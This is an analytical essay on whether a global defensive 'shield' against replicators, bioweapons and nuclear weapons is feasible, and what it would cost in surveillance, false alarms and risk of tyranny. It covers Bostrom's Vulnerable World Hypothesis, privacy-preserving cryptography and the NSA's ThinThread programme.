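Finney and Bradbury disagreed more seriously about efficiency. Finney pointed out that an attacker who wanted to avoid detection would design for low waste heat, so it was wrong to use an estimate for machines that ignore efficiency. By Freitas's own figures, green plants waste only 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon they fix. At 10 megajoules per kilogram, Finney noted, the estimate falls from seven months to about three weeks. Bradbury answered that he knew of no evidence that a machine could be both fast and efficient, since chemistry that wastes almost no energy has to proceed slowly. He expected early nanotechnology to be less efficient than biology, which has had billions of years to improve.

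Bradbury is probably right about the first generation of machines. But his reply gives no minimum for later ones, and Finney's case needs only a tenfold improvement on a figure Drexler gave for designs that weren't meant to be efficient. The corrected heat budget also makes Finney's concern more pressing, since it allows only about three weeks even at 100 megajoules, and two or three days at 10.

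Finney then objected that Freitas treated detection as the hard part and defence as nearly automatic. Bradbury replied that disrupting machines takes fewer resources than building them, and suggested neutron beams as a weapon against delicate machines. With stockpiles ready, he thought, deployment should take "days to weeks", so it would make little difference whether the defenders had 7 months or 20. Deployment time would matter if they had only three weeks, however, and neutron beams would need to be within reach of every outbreak. Neither man discussed simultaneous release at thousands of sites, which would be the hardest case for Bradbury's answer because a stockpile that can reach one site quickly may not be able to reach them all.

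Finney's best point was that Freitas had mismatched the two sides, setting defenders able to inspect every cell on Earth against attackers less efficient than grass. By the time anyone could build such a patrol, Finney wrote, replicators could have destroyed the world ten times over. Bradbury answered that the defence would start with heat and gas monitoring, using technology that already existed, and become more sophisticated as the threat did. But he admitted that the paper had not properly separated early from mature nanotechnology.

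Infrared satellites might be enough against crude, hot replicators, and the patrol against subtle ones. The danger is a subtle replicator that appears while the defenders still have only satellites.

### Why weapons came to seem the greater danger

By 2004 Drexler himself thought the public was worrying about the wrong thing. He and Chris Phoenix, a researcher at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that molecular manufacturing does not need free-living replicators. Factories with fixed internal machinery would be simpler and more efficient. They could make more factories, but their parts could not move about or feed on natural materials.

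*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes the Center on how much more a free-living replicator would need than a factory. In one tiny package, it would have to travel, protect itself from chemicals and ultraviolet light, carry complete blueprints and a computer to read them, break down whatever it found into simple ingredients, and build copies from those. Nobody would combine these abilities by accident, and the Center saw almost no military or commercial reason to do it deliberately. It worried more about blackmailers and about irresponsible hobbyists, the sort of people who release computer viruses.

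Phoenix and Drexler still wanted a ban on building anything that resembled a dangerous replicator, much as Freitas had proposed a moratorium in 2000. But they expected ordinary weapons made with molecular manufacturing to be easier to build and to attract far more money, so they treated the danger mainly as one of military competition and arms control. A government trying to win a war would have little use for a weapon that would also destroy its own farmland. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, complained that talk of runaway machines had diverted attention from military competition. He had an obvious interest in calming the public, since the fear had damaged his field, but the argument that ordinary weapons would be easier to build does not depend on his motives.

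This change undermines much of Freitas's reassurance. His replicators are detectable because they grow outdoors, consume living matter and heat their surroundings. Weapons made in a factory would multiply indoors, where this may be hard to distinguish from ordinary production, and emerge at full strength. A shield against them would have to detect the factory, so measuring its response time from the first tonne of replicators would not help.

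### How far the technology has come

Nobody has built an assembler or a replicator. In *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of “Thermal Censorship”*, Freitas doubted that diamond replicators could work outdoors. His calculations suggested that the diamond-building reactions are extremely reliable at about 80 kelvin (−193°C) but may go wrong at room temperature. One misplaced atom can ruin everything built on top of it, and a microscopic machine has no room for spare production lines or for checking each step. A factory could refrigerate its workspace, so this limit would stop diamond replicators outdoors but not molecular manufacturing. Freitas asked for $30,000 over two years to study the question.

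A replicator that places its 70 million atoms one at a time and cannot repair mistakes would need a failure rate of about one step in 100 million to have an even chance of making a perfect copy. At one failure in a million, that chance falls to about 4 in 10³¹, so the machine would essentially never reproduce. A fairly small loss of reliability could therefore make a world-ending device useless, though machines that repair errors or assemble larger blocks could tolerate more failures.

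Experiments began to catch up with the theory in 2026. CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, builds structures by pressing individual molecules against a surface so that chemical bonds form at a chosen spot. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Freitas and Ralph Merkle, describes experiments with a scanning tunnelling microscope, which images single atoms by measuring a tiny electric current. Normally, a sharp tip moves over a flat sample. The researchers instead stood tall molecules on the sample and brought a flat silicon chip down onto them. Each molecule served both as the tip that imaged the chip and as a tool carrying a pair of carbon atoms.

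The team first removed hydrogen from the chip where it wanted the carbon to go. It then pushed the chip towards a tool in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre, taking an image after each step, until the carbon pair moved across. This worked in 184 of 197 attempts (93 per cent). The team placed nine pairs in the shape of an X and extended some pairs into chains of four carbon atoms. The last step in building two such chains side by side succeeded in 27 of 32 attempts. The team did all of this in a vacuum at 4 kelvin and used a new tool molecule for each transfer.

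Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, also removed silicon atoms. Their first tool deposited carbon about 54 per cent of the time and often pulled out silicon instead, which limited them to about five steps in a row towards a planned structure. They made the tool far more predictable by replacing a single germanium atom with carbon and shortening its legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin, and they used it to carve structures by removing about ten atoms in sequence. They could also pick up some stray atoms afterwards, a first form of error correction.

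These are real steps towards Drexler's machines, but a long way remains. The largest carbon pattern has 18 atoms, whereas Freitas's simplest replicator has 70 million. At a success rate of 93 per cent per step, a hundred steps would all succeed less than once in a thousand tries. A hundred successes out of a hundred is much better, but it shows only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3 per cent. A replicator without error correction needs a failure rate nearer to a millionth of a per cent. The experiments also do not test thermal censorship, because the warmest of them ran at 77 kelvin, almost exactly the temperature at which Freitas expected the chemistry to work.

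## Would all technological activity have to be monitored?

Freitas's satellites, gas monitors and robot patrols watch the environment for something that has already escaped. A shield could instead watch the people, tools and materials that might produce something dangerous, and stop it before release. This choice largely determines how much of human life the shield has to observe. A satellite can detect unexplained heat without anyone knowing what happens inside laboratories, but a shield that prevents attacks has to cover every laboratory where somebody could prepare one.

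*Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a Foresight Institute paper by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, argues that defending against a nanotechnology attack is much more achievable than preventing it. That seems right for threats that develop slowly. Watching the environment is enough if the defenders can detect a release and finish responding before the damage becomes unbearable. This would probably be possible for a replicator released at one site, since it would take weeks to spread around the world. It isn't possible for a nuclear bomb, because the sensors would detect nothing before the explosion. It also wouldn't be possible for replicators that copy themselves every 100 seconds and start from 90,000 places at once, or for weapons that are already at full strength when they leave a hidden molecular factory. To stop these attacks, the shield has to detect the preparations for them.

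### What an observer can see

Preparations for nuclear weapons are the easiest to find because, as Drexler noted, a bomb still needs rare isotopes, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Satellites can help monitor the large plants that produce them. The Foresight Institute adds that ordinary people have no reason to trade in uranium or do anything that resembles a nuclear test, so inspectors can look for both without intruding on anyone's life.

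Nearly all of this protection comes from the scarcity of plutonium and enriched uranium. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that the energy in one kilotonne of explosive yield would cost only about $50,000 as wholesale electricity. He also quotes the American weapons designer Ted Taylor, who thought a crude bomb would be simple to make for anyone who already had the plutonium. Inspectors who track these materials can therefore ignore almost everything else people do.

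Biotechnology has no equivalent of plutonium. A small laboratory could use the same equipment to make Turchin's safe viral vector or his dangerous flu virus, which differ only in how their molecules are arranged. Peterson and colleagues conclude that inspectors would have to verify what happens at the molecular level, and call this "a daunting challenge". The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing or stockpiling biological weapons, but the Foresight Institute points out that nobody has the means to check whether they comply.

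Molecular manufacturing would be even harder to monitor, because it would combine small, general-purpose equipment with ordinary raw materials and a large output. The Foresight Institute expects that people could make a substantial amount of weaponry in a small building, and doubts that homes could stay off limits to monitors. It also suggests that desktop factories might make separating uranium isotopes as easy as 3D printing is today. If so, they would also undermine nuclear monitoring, the one kind that currently works well.

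The Foresight argument treats smallness and generality together, but generality is probably the bigger problem. If only weapon makers used some microscopic process, a monitor would just have to detect it. A fertiliser plant is enormous, but an inspector inside it may still not know whether the owners plan to sell to farmers or bomb makers.

Peterson and colleagues cite the illegal drug trade, which survives at a huge scale after decades of policing, as evidence that present surveillance falls short. They also worry that a secret weapons laboratory could use the same hidden channels for money. But the drug trade is easier to police than a weapons laboratory in one way and harder in another. Dealers need many customers, any of whom might talk to the police, whereas a laboratory needs none and might employ five people. On the other hand, steady demand keeps dealers in business. The consequences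 of failure also differ, because police who miss most of the drugs can try again the next day, while a shield might not get a second try.

### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the best-known argument for monitoring everyone. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

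To illustrate a black ball, Nick Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could not have kept this secret for long, because other physicists would have worked it out. Governments could ban glass, but pieces would lie around for decades. Since some people would want to destroy a city out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happens, many cities would be lost.

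The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. This is well short of extinction, so his argument also covers threats that are not existential risks. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it unreasonable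 to be confident that it is false.

He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable:

- **Type 1, "easy nukes":** individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction.
- **Type 2a, "safe first strike":** powerful actors such as states have strong incentives to use their destructive power.
- **Type 2b, "worse global warming":** a great many people each gain from doing slight damage that adds up to a catastrophe.
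- **Type 0, "surprising strangelets":** a technology carries a hidden risk, so that well-meaning people cause a disaster by accident, as if a physics experiment unexpectedly destroyed the planet.

Close monitoring of individuals mainly helps with "easy nukes", meaning technologies that would let a few people cause mass destruction. A state's control over its own citizens doesn't restrain it when it has reasons to strike first, and Bostrom thinks such control might even make wars between states worse. His remedy there is global governance. Greenhouse gas emissions don't need such close monitoring, because the gases accumulate so slowly that governments can punish polluters afterwards. Monitoring wouldn't prevent hidden risks either, since nobody would stop an experiment that everyone believes is safe.

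Monitoring for easy nukes would have to be almost perfect. Bostrom considers it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He guesses that halving their number would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether a new technology would require one attacker or thousands.

The same reasoning applies to a shield that stops half of them. Suppose that the number of attackers needed for devastation lies between one and 100,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. The range is invented, but it gives results close to his guess for halving:

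| Share of 8,000 attackers stopped | Attackers left | Chance that enough are left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 78% |
| Half | 4,000 | 72% |
| 99% | 80 | 38% |
| 99.9% | 8 | 18% |

A shield that was 99 per cent effective would still leave more than a one in three chance of devastation in this example, even though a police force that prevented 99 per cent of murders would be a historic success.

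### The freedom tag and its price

To illustrate monitoring on the necessary scale, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software classifies in real time what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the recording to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them. Bostrom chose the tag's Orwellian name deliberately, and says his paper does not settle whether such a system would be desirable overall.

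He writes that if the cost fell to around US$140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world continuously would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. The $140 is a hypothetical figure, not an estimate of what a tag and its share of the officers would cost. For the roughly 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would be about $1.1 trillion, or about 1.2 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates. The share falls below 1 per cent after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries. Governments were already spending more than $1.1 trillion on their armed forces, so a cost at that level would not by itself rule the system out.

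The analysis, at least, has become easier since he wrote. David Bader, a professor at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, says in The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) that building profiles of millions of Americans from billions of data points used to be computationally impractical and is now trivial with AI.

It is less clear that the tag would record enough to identify a weapon. A camera can show someone arranging glass, metal and a battery, but a biologist moving clear liquid between tubes makes the same movements whether the liquid contains a vaccine or a weapon. Bostrom's proposal partly addresses this, because the cameras would also record everything people type and have on their screens, so the system could catch a pathogen designed on a computer. The system would probably miss somebody who followed a memorised procedure with legally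 bought materials, unless it also had sensors that could identify molecules.

A worldwide monitoring system would take many years to build, but the warning of a threat could be as short as hours or days. For example, a laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain how to turn it into a weapon the next. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it unused until a threat appears, though he accepts that even on standby it would make oppression more likely.

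### The arithmetic of false alarms

A system that checks everything will raise false alarms even if it is very accurate. Suppose a shield checks ten million laboratories, workshops and factories once a day, and one check in a million wrongly flags a harmless site. The shield would raise ten false alarms a day, or about 3,650 a year. If it also detects one real plot that year, an investigator who picks an alarm at random has a one in 3,651 chance of picking the plot. Cutting the false alarms to ten a year would require an error rate of about three per billion checks.

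Whether 3,650 false alarms a year is too many depends on what happens after an alarm. If an inspector visits the site, ten visits a day is very little work. If defensive machines destroy the site automatically, they destroy ten harmless laboratories a day. Automatic destruction therefore requires far more accurate detection than inspection does, but a fast threat may leave no time to inspect. Daily checks would also be much too rare against machines that copy themselves every 100 seconds. Checking every 100 seconds, with the same error rate per check, would produce more than three million false alarms a year.

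A second test could eliminate most false alarms. If every alarm leads to another test that wrongly confirms only one harmless site in 365, the 3,650 false alarms fall to ten. As with redundant shields, this works only if the two tests make different mistakes. A brewery grows microbes in large tanks, so if one sensor mistakes it for a germ-weapons plant, the next may well do the same. The second test also lets a few more real plots through. If each test independently catches 99 per cent of them, the pair catches about 98 per cent.

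The shield's owners could measure how often it raises false alarms. With ten million sites, it would make more than a billion checks in four months, nearly all of them on harmless activity. They could not measure how often it misses real plots in the same way, because such plots are rare and the people behind them try to look harmless. The owners would face constant pressure to reduce false alarms, and doing so would probably cause the shield to miss more plots.

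Financial monitoring already produces too many alerts. FinCEN, the financial crimes unit of the US Treasury, receives roughly four million reports of suspicious activity a year and reads almost none of them, McKenzie says in the podcast episode *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*. Immigration agents, however, run about a million searches a year on the database of these reports. An unread archive can help someone who already has a suspect, but a shield has to identify suspects before they attack.

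The best-known false alarm came in 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, disregarded the report, and the Foresight Institute credits him with preventing a nuclear war. Drexler's orbital missile defence wouldn't have responded to five missiles either, since he wanted it to respond only to about a thousand. A threshold that high protects well against false alarms, but it suits only threats that arrive in large numbers, and a shield against replicators couldn't wait for a thousand outbreaks.

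### How would a monitor know what to look for?

All of these calculations assume that the shield can recognise dangerous activity. Nielsen argues that some dangers may be impossible to suspect until people understand the science behind them. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, because carbon dioxide puts out most fires. But burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so a hot enough spark might set the whole desert alight. The inhabitants would have no reason to monitor sparks until they had learned a good deal of chemistry, and by then any of them could start the fire. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but his argument doesn't depend on this particular planet.

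Nielsen argues that an easy catastrophe may be possible on Earth even though none has happened by chance. Random processes have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas a person who understands the subject can search in the right place. He also notes that the danger depends on the surroundings as well as on physics. For example, a virus that most people are immune to is a weak weapon, but it may become an effective one as immunity fades. Any list of things to watch for would therefore need constant revision.

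The astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks this problem is more tractable than the urn metaphor suggests. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he proposes that researchers map which technologies lead to which others, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, and mark the dangerous branches before anyone develops them. He compares these researchers to a car mechanic, who can find a fault without monitoring ten thousand parts because he knows what each group of parts does. Ćirković believes a useful map is possible because new technologies grow out of established ones through steps that engineers can explain, and he puts the burden of proof on anyone who disagrees.

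A map like this would work best where the physics is already known. Drexler and Freitas could calculate a good deal about replicators that nobody can build, and a shield's designers could use such calculations to decide what its sensors should detect. But nobody has seen another civilisation's technology tree, whereas the mechanic has seen many similar cars break down. Ćirković supports his optimism with famous errors, such as Orville Wright's statement that no aircraft would ever fly from New York to Paris. These errors show that experts can wrongly call things impossible, which is a reason to keep trying but also to distrust a map drawn by similar experts, particularly where it marks a branch as safe.

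A good map would also show attackers where to look. Szilard faced this problem when he tried to persuade colleagues not to publish work on chain reactions. He would convince few of them without explaining the danger, but explaining it would spread the idea. Nielsen suspects that just naming a catastrophic technology can help bring it about, and says early warnings about AI seem to have inspired some founders of the leading AI companies. A shield's watch list would therefore have to be secret, which would make it hard for outsiders to check whether everything on it belonged there.

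The shield could avoid some of this by looking for effects instead of causes. A satellite can detect a hillside heating up for no known reason without a list of replicator designs. Watching the environment this way helps only with threats that leave time to respond. The same approach in laboratories would flag any unfamiliar activity, and the false alarms would be overwhelming because most research activity is unfamiliar.

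Ćirković also fears that surveillance could create the attackers it is supposed to catch. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after being persecuted in China's Cultural Revolution. He argues that creeping totalitarianism would radicalise more people, and governments would respond with more surveillance. His main evidence is the novel, and he gives no figures. A shield that stopped 99 per cent of attackers would still reduce the number who got through, unless it multiplied the number of attackers a hundredfold. The effect matters more for a less effective system, which might anger many people and stop few attackers. Nielsen suspects that there are other solutions, but asks whether engineers could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with strong guarantees for both liberty and safety.

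### Where chokepoints could replace total coverage

A chokepoint is something an attacker must have that few other people need or supply. Monitoring chokepoints greatly reduces the number of places to watch. In the invented example, if the shield could check 1,000 suppliers a day instead of ten million sites, the same error rate of one in a million would give about one false alarm every three years.

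| Threat | Possible chokepoint | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Cheap ways to enrich uranium |
| Engineered pathogens | Made-to-order DNA, specialised equipment, trained staff | Cheap machines for making DNA at home |
| Weapons or replicators built by assemblers | The first assemblers and the tools for making them | One unrestricted assembler in private hands |
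| "Easy nukes" | None | |

Nuclear weapons are the clear example of a technology that can be monitored at chokepoints, as long as uranium enrichment stays difficult. Bostrom would therefore discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, since slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for losing that barrier.

For pathogens, Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies should make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs a machine to do it. Governments could also license amateur biologists and check the backgrounds of certain laboratory workers. These measures would cover a few thousand firms and laboratories rather than every home. They would also leave gaps, because somebody turned away in one country could look for a laxer one. Bostrom also noted in 2019 that existing rules concentrated on samples of dangerous microbes, while information and equipment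 were becoming the greater concern. Chokepoints like these can probably reduce the danger as long as making a pathogen takes scarce skills or equipment. If it ever became possible with kitchen equipment, only near-total monitoring could prevent an attack, and defenders would have to rely mainly on detecting and containing outbreaks.

Assemblers would be easiest to monitor at first, because few laboratories have the equipment for even the first steps that researchers reported in 2026. But one unrestricted assembler could build others from common elements, and after that a monitor would have to watch every small building in the world. Drexler's limited assemblers would avoid this problem because their restrictions would be built in. That works only if every assembler is restricted from the start and nobody builds one without the restrictions.

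## Can such monitoring protect privacy and resist abuse?

A system that can find one weapon-maker among ten million sites can also find a journalist's source, a banned prayer meeting or the organisers of a strike. If it can also act on what it finds, its owners can stop those people too, and it may never be possible to remove the owners from power. A permanent global tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe, even if everyone survived.

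### Why such a tyranny might last

In 1986, Drexler thought worldwide policing might be as dangerous as the threat it was meant to stop, partly because tiny machines and AI could watch, drug and govern a population. He observed that even ruthless police have no use for nuclear weapons, because bombs only blow things up. Rulers have also always needed people as workers, and Drexler expected advanced technology to end that need.

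Rulers have needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. The Foresight Institute points out that since the Nuremberg trials, individuals have been expected to disobey illegitimate orders. Robots will obey such orders unless their designers build in some resistance, and the institute expects governments to deploy them before anyone knows how to do that. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues that one wicked official can do limited damage, but an AI system could eventually do the work of whole bureaucracies and hide what it had done. LawAI sees a case for Congress to adjust its checks on the executive, which now include confirming senior officials.

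The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2005), argued that a totalitarian state lasts only if it solves the problem of succession. While free countries exist, it must either expose its future leaders to them, which weakens their belief in the system, or fall behind. Caplan therefore saw two great dangers: any technology that helps with succession and any movement towards world government. An automated worldwide shield could pose both, because it would have no outside rivals and its rules could stay in force after their authors were gone.

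On Econlib in 2008, Caplan called the prospect of exaggerated doomsday fears leading to a totalitarian world government scary, but said he had never lost a night's sleep over campaigns against global warming and asteroids ending that way. His lack of worry is reasonable for those two threats, because defending against them doesn't require watching individuals, but a shield against weapons made in basements probably would.

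In *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, a speaker at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies argues, by contrast, that futurists notice the harm governments do and overlook the harm of having none. The speaker says Somalia is worse for the average person than Soviet Russia was. Even if that is right, it doesn't answer the worry about permanence, because Stalin died in 1953 and his successors released many of his prisoners.

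The risk of tyranny doesn't rule out a shield, but it has to be weighed against the risk the shield removes. Suppose a shield removed a 5 per cent chance of extinction and added a 10 per cent chance of permanent tyranny. It would do more harm than good in the view of anyone who thought the tyranny more than half as bad as extinction. One participant in the discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on Bostrom's hypothesis, doubts that mass surveillance under any familiar form of government would even stop an engineered pandemic, and suggests very good vaccines instead.

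### Hanson's single point of failure

The economist Robin Hanson has a different worry, which applies even to a world government that isn't tyrannical. In *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he imagines a person whose mood changes every month and who dies in any month when it turns suicidal. To live 83 years, that person needs about 1,000 safe months in a row. A world government would also have to avoid every suicidal turn, but with everybody's lives at stake. By suicide Hanson also means misjudgment or refusal to listen to reason that ends in self-destruction. When one power among many destroys itself, the others take over its place and resources, but a world government would leave no other power to do so.

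Readers of Overcoming Bias objected that governments don't change mood the way individuals do, since a new mood may need years to win a majority. One reader applied an ordinary human suicide rate, 13.42 per 100,000 a year, to a world government, which gave it a 98.7 per cent chance of lasting a century and a 26 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years. The rate is arbitrary, but if the real one is similar, Hanson's problem is fairly small over the next hundred years and serious over millennia.

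Another reader thought disarmament would help more than division, and the same arithmetic shows when that is true. If there are ten independent powers, each with that yearly rate of self-destruction, and any of them can also destroy the rest of the world, the chance that civilisation lasts 10,000 years falls from 26 per cent to about one in 670,000. If none of them can, civilisation ends only when all ten destroy themselves before anyone replaces them, which would almost never happen. Having many powers is therefore safer only if each can survive the others' mistakes, which may not be true of today's nuclear powers.

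Hanson later put more weight on stability than on suicide. In *Our Likely Future Filter* he describes an entrenched world government that stops anyone from leaving to settle other stars. Once innovation runs out, that government would only have to keep control. Elsewhere on Overcoming Bias he notes that a world government with no outside threats could preserve itself even if it did harm, though he also expects it to over-reach as empires do. A government without competitors is therefore more likely either to kill itself or to last forever.

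### The bomb-sniffing dog

According to the technical replies, a shield may have to observe a great deal, but no person has to see what it observes.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on technology and governance, illustrated the idea in a 2018 talk with the example of a police officer who wants to know whether a bag contains a bomb. The officer can open the bag and see everything in it, or leave it shut and learn nothing. A third option is to use a bomb-sniffing dog and open the bag only if the dog barks. If the dog is always right, the officer learns only whether there is a bomb. The bag's owner can also see that the officer used a dog and hear whether it barked, so the officer can't easily lie about the result.

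A more accurate dog protects both privacy and security. In the earlier example of ten million sites, inspectors would enter about 3,650 harmless ones a year, less than 0.1 per cent of the total. That is far less intrusive than sending a camera feed from every site to a police station.

Garfinkel expects automation to help with accountability too. Auditing one program is easier than auditing thousands of analysts, and a program has a measurable error rate. Automation also makes it less likely that surveillance will be used to spy on former partners, which analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) did often enough to have a slang term for it, "LoveInt".

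But retraining a sniffer dog takes a long time, whereas an operator can secretly change monitoring software everywhere overnight to look for something else. A monitoring system needs a way to search data without exposing it, and a way to convince outsiders that it searches only for what they agreed to.

### Searching data that nobody can read

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a result from their combined data without showing the data to one another. In Garfinkel's example, police are looking for someone who robbed three banks. They could collect the records of tens of thousands of people from the phone towers near the banks and look for a number that appears at all three. A method published in 2014 finds the overlap without the police collecting those records, so they learn perhaps one or two names.

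Suppose, for example, that suppliers must report anyone who buys more than 100 grams of some chemical, and a customer avoids being reported by buying 40, 25 and 60 grams from three of them. Each supplier splits the amount it sold into three numbers, choosing two at random and setting the third so that the last three digits of the three numbers' sum match that amount. It sends one number to each of three servers.

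| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Last three digits of sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier A (40 g) | 512 | 731 | 797 | 040 |
| Supplier B (25 g) | 118 | 304 | 603 | 025 |
| Supplier C (60 g) | 890 | 055 | 115 | 060 |
| Last three digits of column total | 520 | 090 | 515 | 125 |

Each server sees only random-looking numbers. When the servers publish their column totals, everyone learns that the customer bought 125 grams, but not how much came from which supplier. With more steps, a real system could reveal only that the total is over 100. All three servers together could reconstruct everything, so they need different owners who don't trust each other. The method doesn't catch a customer who gives each supplier a different name.

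Homomorphic encryption does a similar job with one computer. The owner encrypts the data, the computer calculates with the encrypted version, and only someone with the key can read the result. The Foresight Institute mentions face recognition systems that work this way and report only whether an image contains a suspect's face. The key usually also unlocks the original data, so the designers have to decide who holds it, or split it among several holders.

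Neither method protects data before encryption. A camera in a laboratory still sees the laboratory.

### Proving that the software follows its rule

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose Ann has a red ball and a green ball, and her colour-blind friend Tom thinks they are identical. Tom puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ann says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she would have to guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. So 20 correct answers convince Tom that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

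An operator of a shield could use the same principle by first publishing a commitment that fixes its detection program without revealing it. Each time it raised an alarm, it would publish a proof that this program had produced it. Garfinkel credits a 2016 paper by Joshua Kroll with showing that an agency can often prove that it still follows a publicly approved procedure, and that the procedure has certain formal properties such as fairness, without publishing the details.

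This partly solves the problem of secret watch lists. A panel of judges, or of rival governments, could inspect a list once and later check that nobody had added to it. Somebody would still have to judge whether the list was sensible, because "contains only weapons" isn't a mathematical property. The proof also doesn't cover any second program that the operator secretly runs on the same data.

### Drexler's structured transparency

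Drexler (2024), in *Security without Dystopia*, groups tools like these as structured transparency, meaning arrangements that reveal only agreed facts from sensitive data. Some of his tools need no advanced mathematics. A system can limit how many questions investigators may ask, refuse certain kinds of question, seal old records, or require several people's keys for a sensitive step.

He sketches how a country might look for hijackers or bioterrorists:

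1. AI systems inside a secure boundary read rich data from many sources.
2. They can follow any clue, but can report only specific signs of a threat.
3. Human investigators can then ask a limited number of questions about that case.
4. Strong evidence unlocks more data, much as a subpoena does.
5. Decision-makers receive the focused result.

The limit on questions prevents mass surveillance by humans but does much less against targeted persecution. If investigators in a country of 300 million people could ask about 1,000 people a day, they would need over 800 years to ask about everyone, even if every other safeguard failed. But a government that wants to crush its opposition may need to ask about only 500 people, which would take half a day. The limit also doesn't restrict the AI inside the boundary, which reads everything, so it no longer helps if somebody breaks through that boundary or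 secretly changes the AI's instructions.

Drexler's best evidence is that enemies have accepted arrangements of this kind. He cites surveillance flights with restricted cameras, missile site inspections limited in frequency and location, and missile silos left visible to satellites. Each side learned what it needed to check an agreement and not much else. But these cases involved missiles and silos, which are large enough to count from a distance. Drexler accepts that larger systems are more complex, can fail or be attacked in more ways, and require more trust.

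*Defense-favoured coordination*, a set of design sketches, makes a related proposal in which groups give a secure AI intermediary information too sensitive to show each other. Again, this works only if all the groups can trust the intermediary.

### What happened to ThinThread

The NSA once had a prototype of a monitoring system that better protected privacy. In 1996 a team under Ed Loomis, a computer systems designer, began work on software that would scan internet traffic, pick out what was valuable, and delete or encrypt the rest. Its successor, ThinThread, masked Americans' data. Peterson and colleagues write that ThinThread decrypted a person's data only if a judge found probable cause to connect that person with serious crime. William Binney, a senior technical official, built the part that analysed the data.

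The agency preferred Trailblazer, a much larger project that it gave to the contractor SAIC. The Intercept's *Former CIA Analyst Sues Defense Department to Vindicate NSA Whistleblowers* (2017) reports that the agency's director, Michael Hayden, wanted to cover phone calls as well as the internet. His lawyers also doubted that ThinThread would work globally, and worried that it would collect too much American data even if it masked it afterwards. Some of his senior officials had come from SAIC.

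According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004), Trailblazer began in the 2000 fiscal year and was not due to start operating until 2009. Peterson and colleagues place ThinThread's cancellation just before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Panic after the attacks therefore can't explain the cancellation, but it may explain why parts of ThinThread's analysis later went into the secret surveillance programme Stellar Wind without the privacy protections.

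Loomis, Binney and their colleague Kirk Wiebe retired that October and complained to the Inspector General in 2002 (Just Security, *Hayden, NSA, and the Road to 9/11*). The resulting audit severely criticised the agency for wasting resources on Trailblazer, according to Type Investigations (2013). Management rejected two of the audit's six recommendations and accepted the other four only in part. In 2007 the FBI raided the homes of the people who had complained. Thomas Drake, an executive who had helped the auditors, later faced espionage charges for talking to a reporter, and the case ended when he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. Pat Eddington, a former CIA analyst, sued for the records in 2017 and obtained some after more than three and a half years.

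Most of this story comes from people who built or championed ThinThread, and The Intercept concludes that nobody ever settled which system was better. But the case against relying on an agency's goodwill holds even if Hayden was right that a prototype could not handle the world's communications. The agency could keep the analysis and drop the encryption because it controlled both. Its officials would have faced blame for missing an attack, while the people who lost their privacy didn't know and had no say. The lawyers' objection also meant that masking the data gave the agency little legal benefit.

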